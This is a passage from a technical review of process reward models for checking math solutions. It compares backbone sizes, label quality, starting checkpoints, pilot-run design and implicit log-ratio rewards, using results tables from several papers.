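The best numbers on how the gain changes with model size come from a verifier that scores whole solutions. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on Qwen2.5-Math backbones with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters. Their method, CausalRM, tries to keep superficial features such as solution length out of the score by splitting the hidden state into two parts and computing the score from only one.

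They report pairwise accuracy, the share of solution pairs in which the model scores the better solution higher. Random guessing would get 50%.

| Test | 1.5B | 7B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 70.0 | 81.7 | 80.6 |
| MATH | 51.8 | 58.4 | 63.5 |
| Algebra222 | 80.1 | 89.9 | 91.6 |
| GSM-Hard | 59.5 | 66.2 | 69.8 |
| ASDiv | 88.2 | 89.9 | 92.6 |
| MAWPS | 86.2 | 92.2 | 94.3 |
| SVAMP | 85.4 | 89.6 | 89.4 |
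| Average | 74.5 | 81.1 | 83.1 |
| Training time (hours) | 0.8 | 6.5 | 26.5 |

The average rises by 6.7 points between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, or 3.0 points per doubling. Between 7 and 72 billion it rises by 2.0 points, or 0.6 per doubling, about a fifth of the earlier rate.

This pattern doesn't hold on every test. On MATH, the 1.5-billion model was barely better than guessing, and scores kept rising up to 72 billion, by 3.0 points per doubling at first and then by 1.5. On GSM8K, the 72-billion model scored 1.1 points lower than the 7-billion one. That drop may be real, since it is more than three times the spread of 0.3 that Yang and colleagues measured over repeated runs at 7 billion. They list a single learning rate for training their reward models, and a rate that suits 7 billion parameters may not suit 72 billion.

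These results support the step-classifier results only indirectly. Judging which of two finished solutions is better is easier than finding the exact line where one went wrong, so a small backbone might get close to its limit sooner. The Qwen PRMs fit that idea, since they gained more on ProcessBench than in best-of-8 over the same range, but the units differ too much for this comparison to settle the question.

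### Why the gains might shrink

Three explanations are common, and they lead to different decisions. The tests may have a ceiling, in which case the larger model may still be better in ways they can't measure. The labels may contain errors, in which case money is better spent on labels than on a larger model. Or the training set may be too small to make use of a larger model, which becomes worthwhile once there is more data.

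A test ceiling explains some of the flattening but probably not most of it. In the CausalRM results, the three easiest tests started above 85% at 1.5 billion parameters and had little room to improve. But the slowdown remains when gains are measured as a share of the remaining errors. The average error rate fell from 25.5% to 18.9% and then to 16.9%, so each doubling in model size removed about 13% of the remaining errors in the lower range and only about 3% in the upper range. Mislabelled test pairs could produce the same pattern by limiting the achievable score, but the 72-billion-parameter model is unlikely to be near such a limit at 80.6% on GSM8K.

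Zhang and colleagues report that o1-mini, a 2024 OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers, scored 87.9 on ProcessBench when prompted to check the solutions. Their 72-billion-parameter Qwen PRM scored 9.6 points lower. The comparison shows only that higher scores are possible on the benchmark, since a model that writes out its checking has an advantage over a step classifier.

Label errors matter more than model size in the experiments that allow a comparison. Random errors should partly cancel out over a large dataset, but systematic ones don't. If continuation labels often mark wrong steps as correct, a larger backbone can learn that error at least as well as a smaller one. Zhang and colleagues trained a PRM on 3 million samples labelled by continuations and got an F1 of 40.2. Removing the samples on which a judge model disagreed left 1.5 million and raised the F1 to 66.5. This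 gain of 26 points compares with 4.8 points from using ten times the parameters.

Small choices within one labelling method changed F1 about as much as model size did. Zhang and colleagues started with the *Math-Shepherd* rule, which labels a step correct if at least one continuation from it succeeds. When they required more than seven-eighths of the continuations to succeed, F1 fell from 40.2 to 29.5. After filtering, F1 was 66.5 with yes-or-no labels and 49.3 with the proportion of successful continuations as the label.

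These experiments show that labels limited the PRMs at one size. They don't show that label errors caused the gains from size to shrink. Showing that would require training the same backbones on both clean and noisy labels. The beam-search table above comes closest, with two sizes and six training methods. In the row with no gain from size, the PRM learned from its own guesses and had nearly collapsed as a step checker, with its 4-billion-parameter version scoring 2.1 on ProcessBench. So very bad labels can eliminate the benefit of a larger backbone, but these sweeps don't show what moderately noisy labels do.

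### Size against the amount of training data

The third explanation, too little data, is the oldest. In 2021, *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* compared GPT-3 verifiers with 6 billion and 175 billion parameters on grade-school problems. With few training problems, verifiers did no better than fine-tuning the generator. The 175-billion verifiers needed fewer training problems than the 6-billion ones to overtake fine-tuning. A larger backbone has already learned more mathematics, so it probably needs fewer examples to learn what the labels mean.

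If that still holds, a shortage of data should favour the larger backbone, contrary to the third explanation. But that result came from outcome-level verifiers and concerns the point at which verification starts to help. With hundreds of thousands of labelled solutions, the relevant comparison is how much each size gains from more data.

More data of the same kind didn't help much in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues. Increasing the samples labelled by continuations from 860,000 to 3 million raised the ProcessBench score by only 0.1 points and lowered best-of-8 accuracy by 0.4. They also filtered the 860,000 samples down to about 350,000. A PRM trained on the filtered set scored 46.3, and one trained on the full set with the judge model's labels scored 46.5, so removing more than half of the samples lowered the score by only 0.2 points.

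The kind of data seems to matter more than the amount. Chen and colleagues drew 400,000 examples from each of three sets: PRM800K, the Math-Shepherd data, and a mixture of the two that kept only steps where several language models agreed on the errors. The mixture gave the best accuracy. It differed from the other two in both variety and label quality, so the experiment doesn't show which of these helped.

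With the step labels fixed, raising RSP's ratio of outcome-labelled to step-labelled examples from 1 to 9 took beam-search accuracy from about 69% to above 72%, but ProcessBench scores hardly changed. Outcome labels apparently help a PRM steer a search, but locating the exact error depends on labels that mark where errors are. This experiment used one backbone size, and the size sweep used one ratio, so the paper doesn't show whether an 8-billion-parameter backbone would benefit more from the extra examples than a 1.7-billion one.

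None of these sweeps varies size and the amount of data together, but a developer can do it on a modest scale. The test is to train two backbone sizes on a quarter, a half and all of the available labels, with three seeds each, and compare how much each size gains from the last doubling of data:

- If the larger backbone is still improving and the smaller one has levelled off, more labels will widen the gap, and the larger size is the better long-term choice.
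- If both have levelled off well below what other verifiers reach on the same test, the labels are the likely limit. Relabelling a few hundred steps by hand will show how often they are wrong.
- If both are still improving at the same rate, the choice of size can wait, because more data will help whichever one the developer picks.

This takes nine runs per size, which together use about as much compute as five full runs. A developer who doesn't have enough compute to do this with a 72-billion-parameter backbone can do it at 1.5 and 7 billion, where the CausalRM results suggest size matters most.

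## Choosing a starting checkpoint: base, instruction-tuned or math-specialized

Two checkpoints with the same number of parameters can produce very different PRMs. The direct evidence comes mainly from one experiment, in which Li and Li trained the same kind of PRM from six checkpoints. PRMs trained from two versions of the same 1.5-billion-parameter model differed by as much as 14 points.

### Six backbones, one training set

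Li and Li trained every PRM on the public Math-Shepherd data, about 440,000 solutions with labels from sampled continuations. They tested each PRM by best-of-N on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, and scored each solution by its lowest step score. MetaMath-Mistral-7B, MuggleMath-13B and Llama-3-70B-Instruct generated the candidate solutions.

The six checkpoints belong to three families:

- DeepSeek-Math-7B had extra pretraining on mathematics. The base version stops there. The RL version also went through instruction tuning and then reinforcement learning on mathematics problems.
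- Qwen2-Math-1.5B had extra mathematical pretraining too, and comes in a base and an instruction-tuned version.
- MetaMath-7B and MetaMath-13B are general Llama 2 models that their developers fine-tuned on a large set of worked solutions, also called MetaMath, with no extra mathematical pretraining.

The table shows the accuracy of the chosen solutions with 128 candidates per problem.

| Starting checkpoint | 7B generator | 13B generator | 70B generator |
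|---|---|---|---|
| None (a single sample) | 24.4 | 18.4 | 37.4 |
| Qwen2-Math-1.5B, base | 33.2 | 32.4 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2-Math-1.5B, instruction-tuned | 47.6 | 41.4 | 51.0 |
| MetaMath-7B | 33.8 | 30.0 | 44.0 |
| MetaMath-13B | 34.2 | 31.4 | 45.8 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, base | 44.6 | 39.0 | 47.8 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, RL | 44.2 | 37.4 | 55.0 |

The instruction-tuned Qwen checkpoint beat its base version with every generator and every number of candidates. On the 7B generator's solutions, the gap grew from 7.2 points with 8 candidates to 14.4 with 128. The instruction-tuned checkpoint also beat the DeepSeek base checkpoint in all three columns, even though the DeepSeek model has almost five times as many parameters.

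Nearly doubling the size of MetaMath added only 0.4 points with the 7B generator and 1.8 with the 70B one. In this experiment, the choice of checkpoint mattered far more than size.

The two DeepSeek checkpoints are harder to rank. They tied on the 7B generator, the base version was slightly ahead on the 13B one, and the RL version led by 7.2 points on the 70B one. The 70B lead was only about 3 points with 8 to 32 candidates, but it grew with more candidates because the RL version kept improving while the base version fell from its peak of 50.0.

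Li and Li trained one PRM from each checkpoint, so their table doesn't show how much accuracy varies between training runs. A rough estimate comes from another experiment, in which they retrained the DeepSeek base PRM with the same loss on 390,000 of the 440,000 solutions, leaving out the long ones. Across the 15 combinations of generator and candidate count, accuracy changed by 1.2 points on average and by 4.4 at most. The Qwen gap is far larger than that. The DeepSeek differences on the two smaller generators are within that range, and the 7.2-point difference on the 70B generator is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

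A loss function setting also accounts for part of the difference. Li and Li used the same value for all six backbones, and a different value raised the DeepSeek base PRM from 47.8 to 51.4 on the 70B generator. That closes half the gap to the RL version, though the RL version might also have improved with a different value.

### Does the result hold for cross-entropy classifiers?

Most PRMs train with the cross-entropy loss, which gives every step its own target. Li and Li used a ranking loss for the six-backbone comparison, which compares the steps of a solution with each other:

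$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{t=0}^{|C|}\log\frac{\exp(Q_{c_t})}{\sum_{q=0}^{t}\exp(Q_{c_q})+\sum_{w\in W}\exp(Q_w+\zeta)}$$

Here Q is the model's raw score for a step, C is the list of correct steps, and W is the set of wrong ones. $Q_{c_0}$ is fixed at 0 as a reference point. The loss is small when each correct step scores higher than the correct steps before it and exceeds every wrong step's score by more than the margin ζ. This margin, the setting mentioned above, was 4 for all six backbones.

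Li and Li compared the cross-entropy and ranking losses on only one backbone, the DeepSeek base checkpoint. With 128 candidates, the PRM trained with cross-entropy scored 42.0, 37.0 and 39.8 on the three generators, while the one trained with the ranking loss scored 44.6, 39.0 and 47.8.

On the two smaller generators, changing the loss moved accuracy by 2 to 3 points, while changing the Qwen checkpoint moved it by 9 to 14. The base checkpoint would overtake the instruction-tuned one only if cross-entropy helped it much more. This seems unlikely, because the backbone and the hidden state used for scoring are the same with either loss. On the 70B generator, changing the loss moved accuracy as much as switching between the DeepSeek checkpoints, so a developer who trains with cross-entropy may not get a 7-point gain from the RL version.

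The one comparison that used cross-entropy is less encouraging for math-specialized checkpoints. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on the public Math-Shepherd data and compared it with the 7-billion-parameter PRM released with *Math-Shepherd*, which started from Mistral-7B, a general model. The two scored about the same in best-of-8, at 64.3 and 64.2, but the math-specialized start was slightly worse on ProcessBench, at 28.9 against 31.5.

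The average combines different results on easier and harder problems. On GSM8K and MATH, the sources of the training problems, the PRM that started from the math-specialized checkpoint located more errors and passed more correct solutions than the Mistral PRM. On the two Olympiad-level subsets, it passed about 94% of correct solutions but located only 4% to 7% of the errors, while the Mistral PRM passed about 72% and located about 15%. The math-specialized PRM was too lenient on hard problems, which lowered its F1, though a different threshold might partly fix this.

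Two teams trained these PRMs with different recipes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the starting checkpoint. The best-of-8 test is also not very sensitive to differences between checkpoints, since the gap between the two Qwen checkpoints in Li and Li's experiment was half as large with 8 candidates as with 128. Still, the comparison shows that starting from a math-specialized, instruction-tuned checkpoint doesn't guarantee a better step checker when the labels are poor.

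### Why the starting checkpoint might matter

A base checkpoint has seen fewer worked solutions than an instruction-tuned one, so it may have to learn both what a solution looks like and which steps are wrong from the step labels. The gap between the Qwen checkpoints fits this explanation.

The MetaMath results are evidence against format as the main cause. MetaMath-7B trained on the same collection of worked solutions as the generator, MetaMath-Mistral-7B, so its training matched the generator's style more closely than that of any other family. It reached 33.8 on the generator's solutions, while the DeepSeek base checkpoint, with no instruction tuning, reached 44.6. Format is also the easiest thing to learn from hundreds of thousands of labelled solutions, so an advantage based on format alone should fade during PRM training.

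A backbone pretrained on more mathematics should be better at recognizing when a step doesn't follow. The DeepSeek base checkpoint beat MetaMath-7B by 10.8, 9.0 and 3.8 points on the three generators, and the main difference between them is mathematical pretraining. They also come from different model families and years, which could explain part of the gap. The Qwen base checkpoint, with 1.5 billion parameters and mathematical pretraining, roughly matched MetaMath-7B on the smaller generators.

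*AceMath* has a cleaner test, though it measures problem solving and not verification. It applied the same instruction tuning to general and math-specialized base checkpoints of the Qwen2.5 family. At 7 billion parameters, the math-specialized start solved 67.2% of problems on average and the general one 64.2%. The gap was larger at 1.5 billion parameters and only 0.7 points at 72 billion. *AceMath* suggests that larger models need less extra pretraining because they already have enough mathematical ability. If verifiers follow the same pattern, a math-specialized checkpoint helps most when the PRM is small.

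Pretraining can't fully explain the results either, because the two Qwen checkpoints in Li and Li's experiment share their mathematical pretraining but finished 14 points apart.

Better problem solving doesn't always carry over to verification. *AceMath* trained outcome reward models from two instruction-tuned checkpoints built on the same math-specialized base, its own and Qwen's. At 7 billion parameters, the AceMath checkpoint scored 3.9 points higher than Qwen's at solving problems, but the reward model trained from it was only 0.5 points better in best-of-8. At 72 billion, the gaps were 3.7 and 0.4 points. Once a checkpoint has had mathematical pretraining and competent instruction tuning, differences in the tuning data seem to matter little, at least for scoring whole solutions.

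Instruction tuning on filtered solutions, and especially reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers, might teach a model to represent whether a derivation is correct so far. A PRM that starts from such a model would only need to extract and sharpen that representation. The DeepSeek RL checkpoint's lead on the 70B generator is consistent with this explanation. But that checkpoint also differs from the base version in its instruction tuning, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

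The direct way to test for such features is to fit a probe, a small classifier, to the hidden states of a frozen model. *ReProbe* (2025) uses probes of a model's internal states to check reasoning steps without a separate PRM, partly because PRMs add memory and computation and often work only in the domain of their training data. This can work only if the hidden states of an ordinary language model already carry some information about whether a step is right. The method doesn't show whether one kind of checkpoint carries more of this information than another. Testing that would require fitting the same probe, with the same labels, to a base checkpoint and its instruction-tuned version.

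Probe results may also be a poor guide to the trained PRM, because fine-tuning probably changes what the backbone represents, as the control experiment in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* suggests.

Results from prompted models suggest that mathematical tuning can make a model worse at checking solutions. When Zhang and colleagues asked two 72-billion-parameter models to find the first error in ProcessBench solutions, the general Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored 61.2 and the math-specialized Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct scored 45.5. The math-specialized model passed at least 94% of the correct solutions in every subset but located only 19% of the errors in the hardest one. Mathematical skill alone therefore doesn't make a model good at finding errors. A model tuned narrowly to write solutions may be bad at following an instruction to criticize one. PRM training uses labels instead of an instruction,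 so this problem may disappear.

A better checkpoint may also just learn faster, as Li and Li's results with less data suggest. Their DeepSeek base PRM, trained with cross-entropy on three-quarters of the data, scored between 31.8 and 34.6 on the 7B generator as the number of candidates rose from 8 to 128. Their Qwen base PRM, trained on all the data with the ranking loss, scored between 31.4 and 34.6. With all the data, the DeepSeek PRM reached 42.0. The Qwen base PRM may therefore have still been learning when training stopped, in which case longer training would have narrowed the gap to the instruction-tuned version. Li and Li didn't test this.

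The evidence is strongest for mathematical pretraining and for whatever instruction tuning adds beyond format. The evidence that a starting checkpoint already has features for detecting errors is suggestive. These experiments don't show how much of the instruction-tuned advantage would remain after longer training.

### What published PRMs start from

Developers of PRMs have used nearly every kind of checkpoint, and few explain why.

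Zhang and colleagues give no reason for starting their released PRMs from Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct checkpoints. The choice agrees with Li and Li's results on the previous Qwen generation, and the checkpoints were also the strongest math models from Zhang's team at each size.

In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang and colleagues built their GSM8K verifier on LLaMA2-70B, a general model, and their MATH verifier on LLemma-34B, which had extra mathematical pretraining. They give no reason, but their results suggest one, since each model was the better generator of the two on the problems it had to judge. With majority vote, LLaMA2-70B solved 88.0% of GSM8K and LLemma-34B solved 82.6%. On the harder MATH-500, LLemma-34B solved 44.2% and LLaMA2-70B solved 39.4%, despite having twice the parameters. For reinforcement learning, where the reward model has to score many samples, they switched to the much smaller Mistral-7B.

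Lightman and colleagues report that tuning base GPT-4 on MathMix improved its mathematical reasoning. They did this before training it on step labels, and prepared their smaller models, which had about 200 times less pretraining compute, the same way. They don't report a PRM trained without MathMix, so their work doesn't show how much MathMix contributed to the PRM's performance.

General instruction-tuned models are also in use. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) describes PRMs that start from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the same model wrote the solutions in the training set. In that method the reward comes from comparing two language models, the trained one and a reference copy:

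$$r = \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the probability a model assigns to the solution y and β is a scaling constant, set to 0.05. The backbone keeps its next-token layer, and its probabilities for the text are the raw material of the score. A checkpoint that already writes solutions in the same style is a natural fit here, which may be less true of an ordinary step classifier.

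*AceMath* starts each reward model from its own math-specialized, instruction-tuned solver. It also reports an ablation, which is rare for published choices of this kind, comparing that solver with Qwen's as the starting checkpoint. The difference was half a point.

In 2023 a developer could get a large gain by adding mathematics to a general model, but newer base checkpoints may already contain much of what instruction tuning used to add. In *AceMath*, two-stage instruction tuning, with mathematics and code concentrated in one stage, beat single-stage tuning on the same data by 3.3 points on Llama 3.1 8B but by only 0.8 points on Qwen2.5-7B. The paper suggests that the gain was smaller on Qwen2.5 because its pretraining had already included mathematics and code data. A gap as wide as the one between the two Qwen2-Math checkpoints may therefore be less common among current models.

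### Other domains and reasoning-trained checkpoints

A math-specialized start may help less outside mathematics. *VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested math PRMs on MMLU-Pro, which has college-level multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated 16 solutions per question, and the PRM's scores weighted each solution's vote. Qwen's PRM trained on PRM800K beat plain majority vote by 4.8 points in mathematics, 2.9 in physics and 2.0 in chemistry, but by only 0.3 in philosophy and 0.2 in history. Each subject has at most 150 questions, so the small gains are indistinguishable from zero.

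Zeng and colleagues started from a math PRM and fine-tuned it on solutions from all 14 subjects. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct labelled the roughly 84,000 solutions, and a manual check of a small sample suggested that about three-quarters of the labels were right. The new PRM improved on majority vote by 7.9% in law, compared with 1.3% for the Qwen math PRM. Starting from a math-specialized checkpoint evidently doesn't prevent a PRM from learning other subjects. But the gain came from the new labels, so a developer who needs a verifier for law or medicine should pilot a general instruction-tuned checkpoint alongside the math-specialized one.

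Reasoning-trained checkpoints are models trained with reinforcement learning to write long chains of working before they answer. They do well as prompted checkers. In the ProcessBench comparison by Zhang and colleagues, QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Qwen, scored 71.5, about 10 points more than the general Qwen2.5 model with over twice its parameters. But like o1-mini, QwQ writes out its checking, so a step classifier built on it might lose some of the advantage.

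The closest test of starting a step classifier from a reasoning-trained model used the DeepSeek RL checkpoint, which predates the long-reasoning models. That checkpoint did no better than its base version when judging weak generators, but clearly better when judging the strong one. This justifies including a reasoning-trained candidate when the PRM will judge a strong generator, but not making it the default.

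For mathematics, the sensible default is a math-specialized, instruction-tuned checkpoint at the planned size. A base checkpoint is a reasonable alternative if it was pretrained on mathematics and the reward model's training set is large.

### Choosing by a pilot run

A pilot run trains a PRM from each candidate checkpoint and compares the results before the developer commits to a full training campaign. The main danger is making it too small. Li and Li trained the DeepSeek base checkpoint with cross-entropy on random portions of the Math-Shepherd data and measured best-of-128 accuracy on MATH-500:

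| Share of the data | 7B generator | 13B generator | 70B generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| No PRM (a single sample) | 24.4 | 18.4 | 37.4 |
| 25% | 17.8 | 13.8 | 30.0 |
| 50% | 19.8 | 13.0 | 29.0 |
| 75% | 33.6 | 31.6 | 38.8 |
| 100% | 42.0 | 37.0 | 39.8 |

When trained on up to half the data, the PRM chose worse than picking a solution at random. Training with the ranking loss gave the same result. One possible cause is that each solution is scored by its lowest-scoring step. A PRM that can't yet tell good steps from bad ones will tend to favour solutions with few steps, including those that stop early or skip the work, because they have fewer chances of a low score.

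A pilot on half of this data would have made a good backbone look useless. It could also have ranked the candidates by how soon they leave the plateau rather than by how good they become, which is what the developer wants to know.

The cause may be too few examples or too few weight updates, and the experiment doesn't show which. In Li and Li's ablation settings, each update uses 2,048 solutions (64 per GPU on eight GPUs, accumulated over four batches), so one pass through 390,000 solutions gives only about 190 updates. A quarter of the full set would give about 54. A smaller pilot might work with smaller batches or more passes, but the developer would have to test that.

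The procedure below takes account of this.

1. Pick three or four candidates at the planned size. Where possible, take them from one family and let them differ in one respect, for example a math-specialized base checkpoint and its instruction-tuned version. Add a general instruction-tuned checkpoint if the PRM will work outside mathematics, and a reasoning-trained one if the generator is strong.

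2. Drop hopeless candidates cheaply. Measure how many development problems each checkpoint solves, and fit a scoring head to its frozen hidden states on a few thousand labelled steps. Neither result should decide between close candidates. In *AceMath*, a solver that was almost 4 points better made a verifier only half a point better.

3. Find the pilot size with one candidate. Train it on the labelled data and plot best-of-N accuracy on development problems as training proceeds. The pilot is long enough when accuracy has risen clearly above a single sample and then levelled off. If it never rises, add updates before concluding that the labels or the checkpoint are bad.

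4. Train every candidate with the same data, head and number of updates, at two learning rates each. Published PRMs and reward models use rates from about 1 × 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻⁶, so 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ and 4 × 10⁻⁶ would be a reasonable pair. Instruction-tuned checkpoints expect special markers around the request and the answer. Leaving them out could remove part of the advantage, so give each candidate its own format. If a candidate's accuracy is still climbing at the end, extend its run.

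5. Test with the generator that the PRM will judge, and with many candidates per problem as well as few. A test on a 7B generator alone would have missed the difference between the two DeepSeek checkpoints, and a test with 8 candidates would have halved the difference between the two Qwen ones. Report majority vote, and the F1 for locating the first error if the PRM will be used to find mistakes.

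6. Repeat the best two with two more seeds each. On 500 problems, the standard error of a paired difference is about 2 points, so a lead under about 4 points is compatible with no difference. If the lead is smaller than that or changes sign between seeds, choose the checkpoint that is cheaper to run or easier to maintain.

Li and Li report that each of their ablation runs at 7 billion parameters took about 4.5 hours on eight A100 GPUs. Training three candidate checkpoints at two learning rates each would take six such runs, or 27 hours. Running two more seeds for each of the best two would add four runs and 18 hours, for a total of about 45 hours, or 360 GPU-hours.

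A pilot of this size can detect a gap like the one between the Qwen checkpoints, and probably one like the gap between the DeepSeek checkpoints on the 70B generator. It can't detect a half-point difference like the one in *AceMath*, which would take about 32,000 test problems at the same rate of disagreement. Collecting more or cleaner labels would almost certainly be a better use of that effort.

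## Starting from the policy, or sharing its weights

The previous section left out one obvious starting checkpoint, the policy itself. Its developer already has the weights, and its solutions are the ones the PRM will score. There are three ways to reuse it:

- **Separate copy.** The developer copies the policy's weights and trains the copy as a verifier.
- **Shared network.** One network has two outputs. The next-token output writes solutions and a scoring output judges them.
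- **Self-judging.** One model writes a solution, then receives it back in a prompt and writes a judgment in text.

A separate copy of the policy saves no memory, because the system still holds two networks. The advantage is that its weights already fit the policy's style. The other two designs save a whole network, but the same weights then produce both the mistakes and the scores for them.

### Copying the policy's weights

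*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* directly compares starting a verifier from the generator with starting it from the pretrained model behind the generator. Starting from the generator worked slightly better, though the paper gives no figures for the difference. The generators were GPT-3 models fine-tuned for two passes over about 7,500 grade-school problems. Each generator wrote 100 solutions per problem, and a verifier then trained on those solutions for one pass. The paper suggests that a verifier scores samples better if it has already learned the generator's language distribution.

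The difference may have been small because these verifiers were trained to predict the next token of worked solutions, much as the generator had been, as well as to predict correctness. A verifier that started from plain GPT-3 would have learned some of what the generator had. Training a PRM only on step labels leaves out next-token prediction, so its starting point could matter more.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, made a similar comparison for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 tuned on human preferences. Their 6-billion-parameter reward model predicted which answer to a general request people would prefer. It did about equally well whether it started from GPT-3 or from the supervised policy, a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on demonstrations of good answers. The final reward model instead started from a GPT-3 model tuned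 on public language datasets, "mostly for historical reasons".

Uesato and colleagues initialized their PRM from their ORM, so they didn't test starting from the policy. That leaves one small gain and one tie as direct evidence, both without published numbers. Starting from the policy looks safe, but neither result suggests an effect as large as the 14-point gap between the two Qwen2-Math checkpoints.

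Familiarity can also come from the training data. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* includes two PRMs, released by the open-source project RLHFlow, that share a Llama-3.1-8B backbone. Judging by their names, one was trained on data from a Mistral model and the other on data from a DeepSeek model. The table shows best-of-64 accuracy on MATH-500.

| Generator | Single sample | PRM with Mistral data | PRM with DeepSeek data |
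|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 9.6 | 30.2 | 25.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 44.6 | 50.6 | 55.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 63.2 | 71.2 | 73.0 |

The PRM trained on Mistral data did 5 points better on the Mistral generator and about 5 points worse on the smaller Llama generator. With 4 or 16 candidates, both gaps were about half as large. This PRM had no Mistral weights, so a developer can make a PRM at least somewhat familiar with the policy's solutions by labelling them for training, whatever the PRM's backbone.

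### One network with two outputs

A shared network needs a scoring output that leaves next-token prediction intact. The verifiers in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* have a very small one. The last layer of a language model computes a logit for every token in the vocabulary, which is a raw number that later becomes a probability. The verifier reserves one special token and rescales its logit ℓ to get the score:

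$$s = a\,\ell + b$$

The gain a and the bias b are the only new parameters. The logits of all the other tokens remain free for writing text.

The network trains on the sum of two losses with equal weight:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{language}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{verifier}}$$

The network predicts a score after every token, and the verifier loss is the squared error between that score and a label for whether the solution reached the right answer. The language loss is ordinary next-token prediction on the original training solutions. Both losses exclude the question tokens. Sampled and original solutions each make up half of the training mix, and because there are 100 sampled solutions for every original one, each original is repeated 100 times.

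The paper calls the joint loss a strict improvement over the verifier loss alone, and gives the same explanation for this as for the benefit of starting from the generator. A verifier trained this way could in principle also write the solutions, but the experiments used a separate generator to prevent overfitting.

That was a concern because, in the training curves for the 6-billion-parameter generator, pass@100 (the ceiling for best-of-100) peaked within the first few passes over the training set and then fell, while single-sample accuracy kept rising. The generator became overconfident and its samples grew too alike. It needed only two passes, whereas one pass of joint training shows the network each original solution 100 times.

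The paper does not rule out combining the two models. Overfitting should also be milder today, since a developer with hundreds of thousands of worked solutions doesn't have to repeat each one so often.

### Implicit process rewards

An implicit PRM has no scoring head. It uses the scaled log-ratio from *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* that the previous section introduced, which compares a trained model with a reference copy. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the log-ratio is a sum over tokens, and the sum can be split at step boundaries. The reward for step t is

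$$r_t = \beta \sum_{i \in \text{step } t} \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid y_{<i})}$$

where $y_i$ is a token, $y_{<i}$ is everything before it, $\pi_\theta$ is the trained model and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference. A step gets a positive reward if the trained model finds it more likely than the reference does.

Training needs only outcome labels. In the cross-entropy version, a sigmoid turns the total reward into a predicted probability that the solution is correct. Suppose a solution has 300 tokens and each is about 1.22 times as likely under the trained model as under the reference model, a log-ratio of 0.2. With β at 0.05, the total reward is 0.05 × 300 × 0.2 = 3, and the sigmoid gives 0.95. The small β keeps the sum over hundreds of tokens from pushing every prediction close to 0 or 1.

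It isn't obvious that a model trained on whole solutions gives sensible scores to partial ones. The paper proves an identity for the total reward up to step t:

$$\sum_{s \le t} r_s = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[e^{r(y)/\beta} \,\middle|\, y_{\le t}\right]$$

The expectation is over all the ways the reference model might finish the solution. By definition, $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ is the trained model's probability for the full text divided by the reference model's. It equals the ratio for the steps already written times the ratio for the continuation. Averaging weights each continuation by its reference probability, which cancels the denominator of the continuation's ratio. That leaves the trained model's probabilities for the continuations, which add up to 1, so the average equals the ratio for the steps already written.

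The score of a partial solution is therefore a kind of average of the final scores it could lead to. As β approaches 0, this average approaches the highest of those scores, and as β grows, it approaches their plain mean. The score predicts future success, so the Qwen team's objection to continuation labels applies here too.

*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) also objects that training fits the total reward to the label at the end of the solution, while in use the model scores partial solutions. The identity doesn't remove this mismatch, because it guarantees only that the partial scores agree with the model's own final scores, which may be wrong for continuations unlike the training data.

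The trained model and the reference usually start from the same checkpoint, and only the first is updated. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) sets up its implicit baseline this way, with the untuned backbone as the reference. It also omits the usual step markers, because an extra token would change the probabilities that define the reward. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) uses the previous snapshot of the policy as the reference, which should keep the reference close to the policy's current outputs.

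*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* uses a training set of 33,000 problems with eight solutions each and compares four losses, three of which (DPO, NCA and KTO) come from work on learning human preferences. In the table below, the verifier column gives the average of best-of-4, 16 and 64 accuracy over the three generators in the earlier table, whose single-sample accuracy averages 39.1%. The solver column shows how many MATH-500 problems the same network solves by itself.

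| Training of the Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct copy | As verifier | As solver |
|---|---|---|
| None (its own log-probabilities are the score) | 45.8 | 45.2 |
| KTO | 45.7 | 46.6 |
| Cross-entropy | 48.4 | 28.6 |
| NCA | 49.4 | 35.6 |
| DPO | 50.4 | 25.8 |

The paper's own *Math-Shepherd*-style PRM, trained on the same data with labels from continuations, averaged 47.8 and took about 39 times as much computation to develop as the cross-entropy version. The gains are modest, though. Neither the cross-entropy nor the KTO version beat majority vote until the paper used their scores to weight the votes.

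The solver column shows a risk in using one network to both solve and verify. Every loss that improved verification cut the model's own accuracy by 10 to 19 points, and the one loss that preserved solving didn't improve verification. These networks were trained only on their verifier data. The language loss in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* might protect the ability to solve problems, but that paper doesn't test its verifiers as generators.

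Scoring with two networks is also slower than scoring with one. With the 8-billion-parameter generator, the whole best-of-N procedure took 2.4 times as long as generating the solutions when the PRM used two networks, and 1.7 times as long when it used one. With the 70-billion-parameter generator, the figures were 1.22 and 1.11. Dropping the reference network after training caused no consistent loss of accuracy, probably because the backbone was already a strong instruction-tuned model.

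### Implicit rewards while the policy trains

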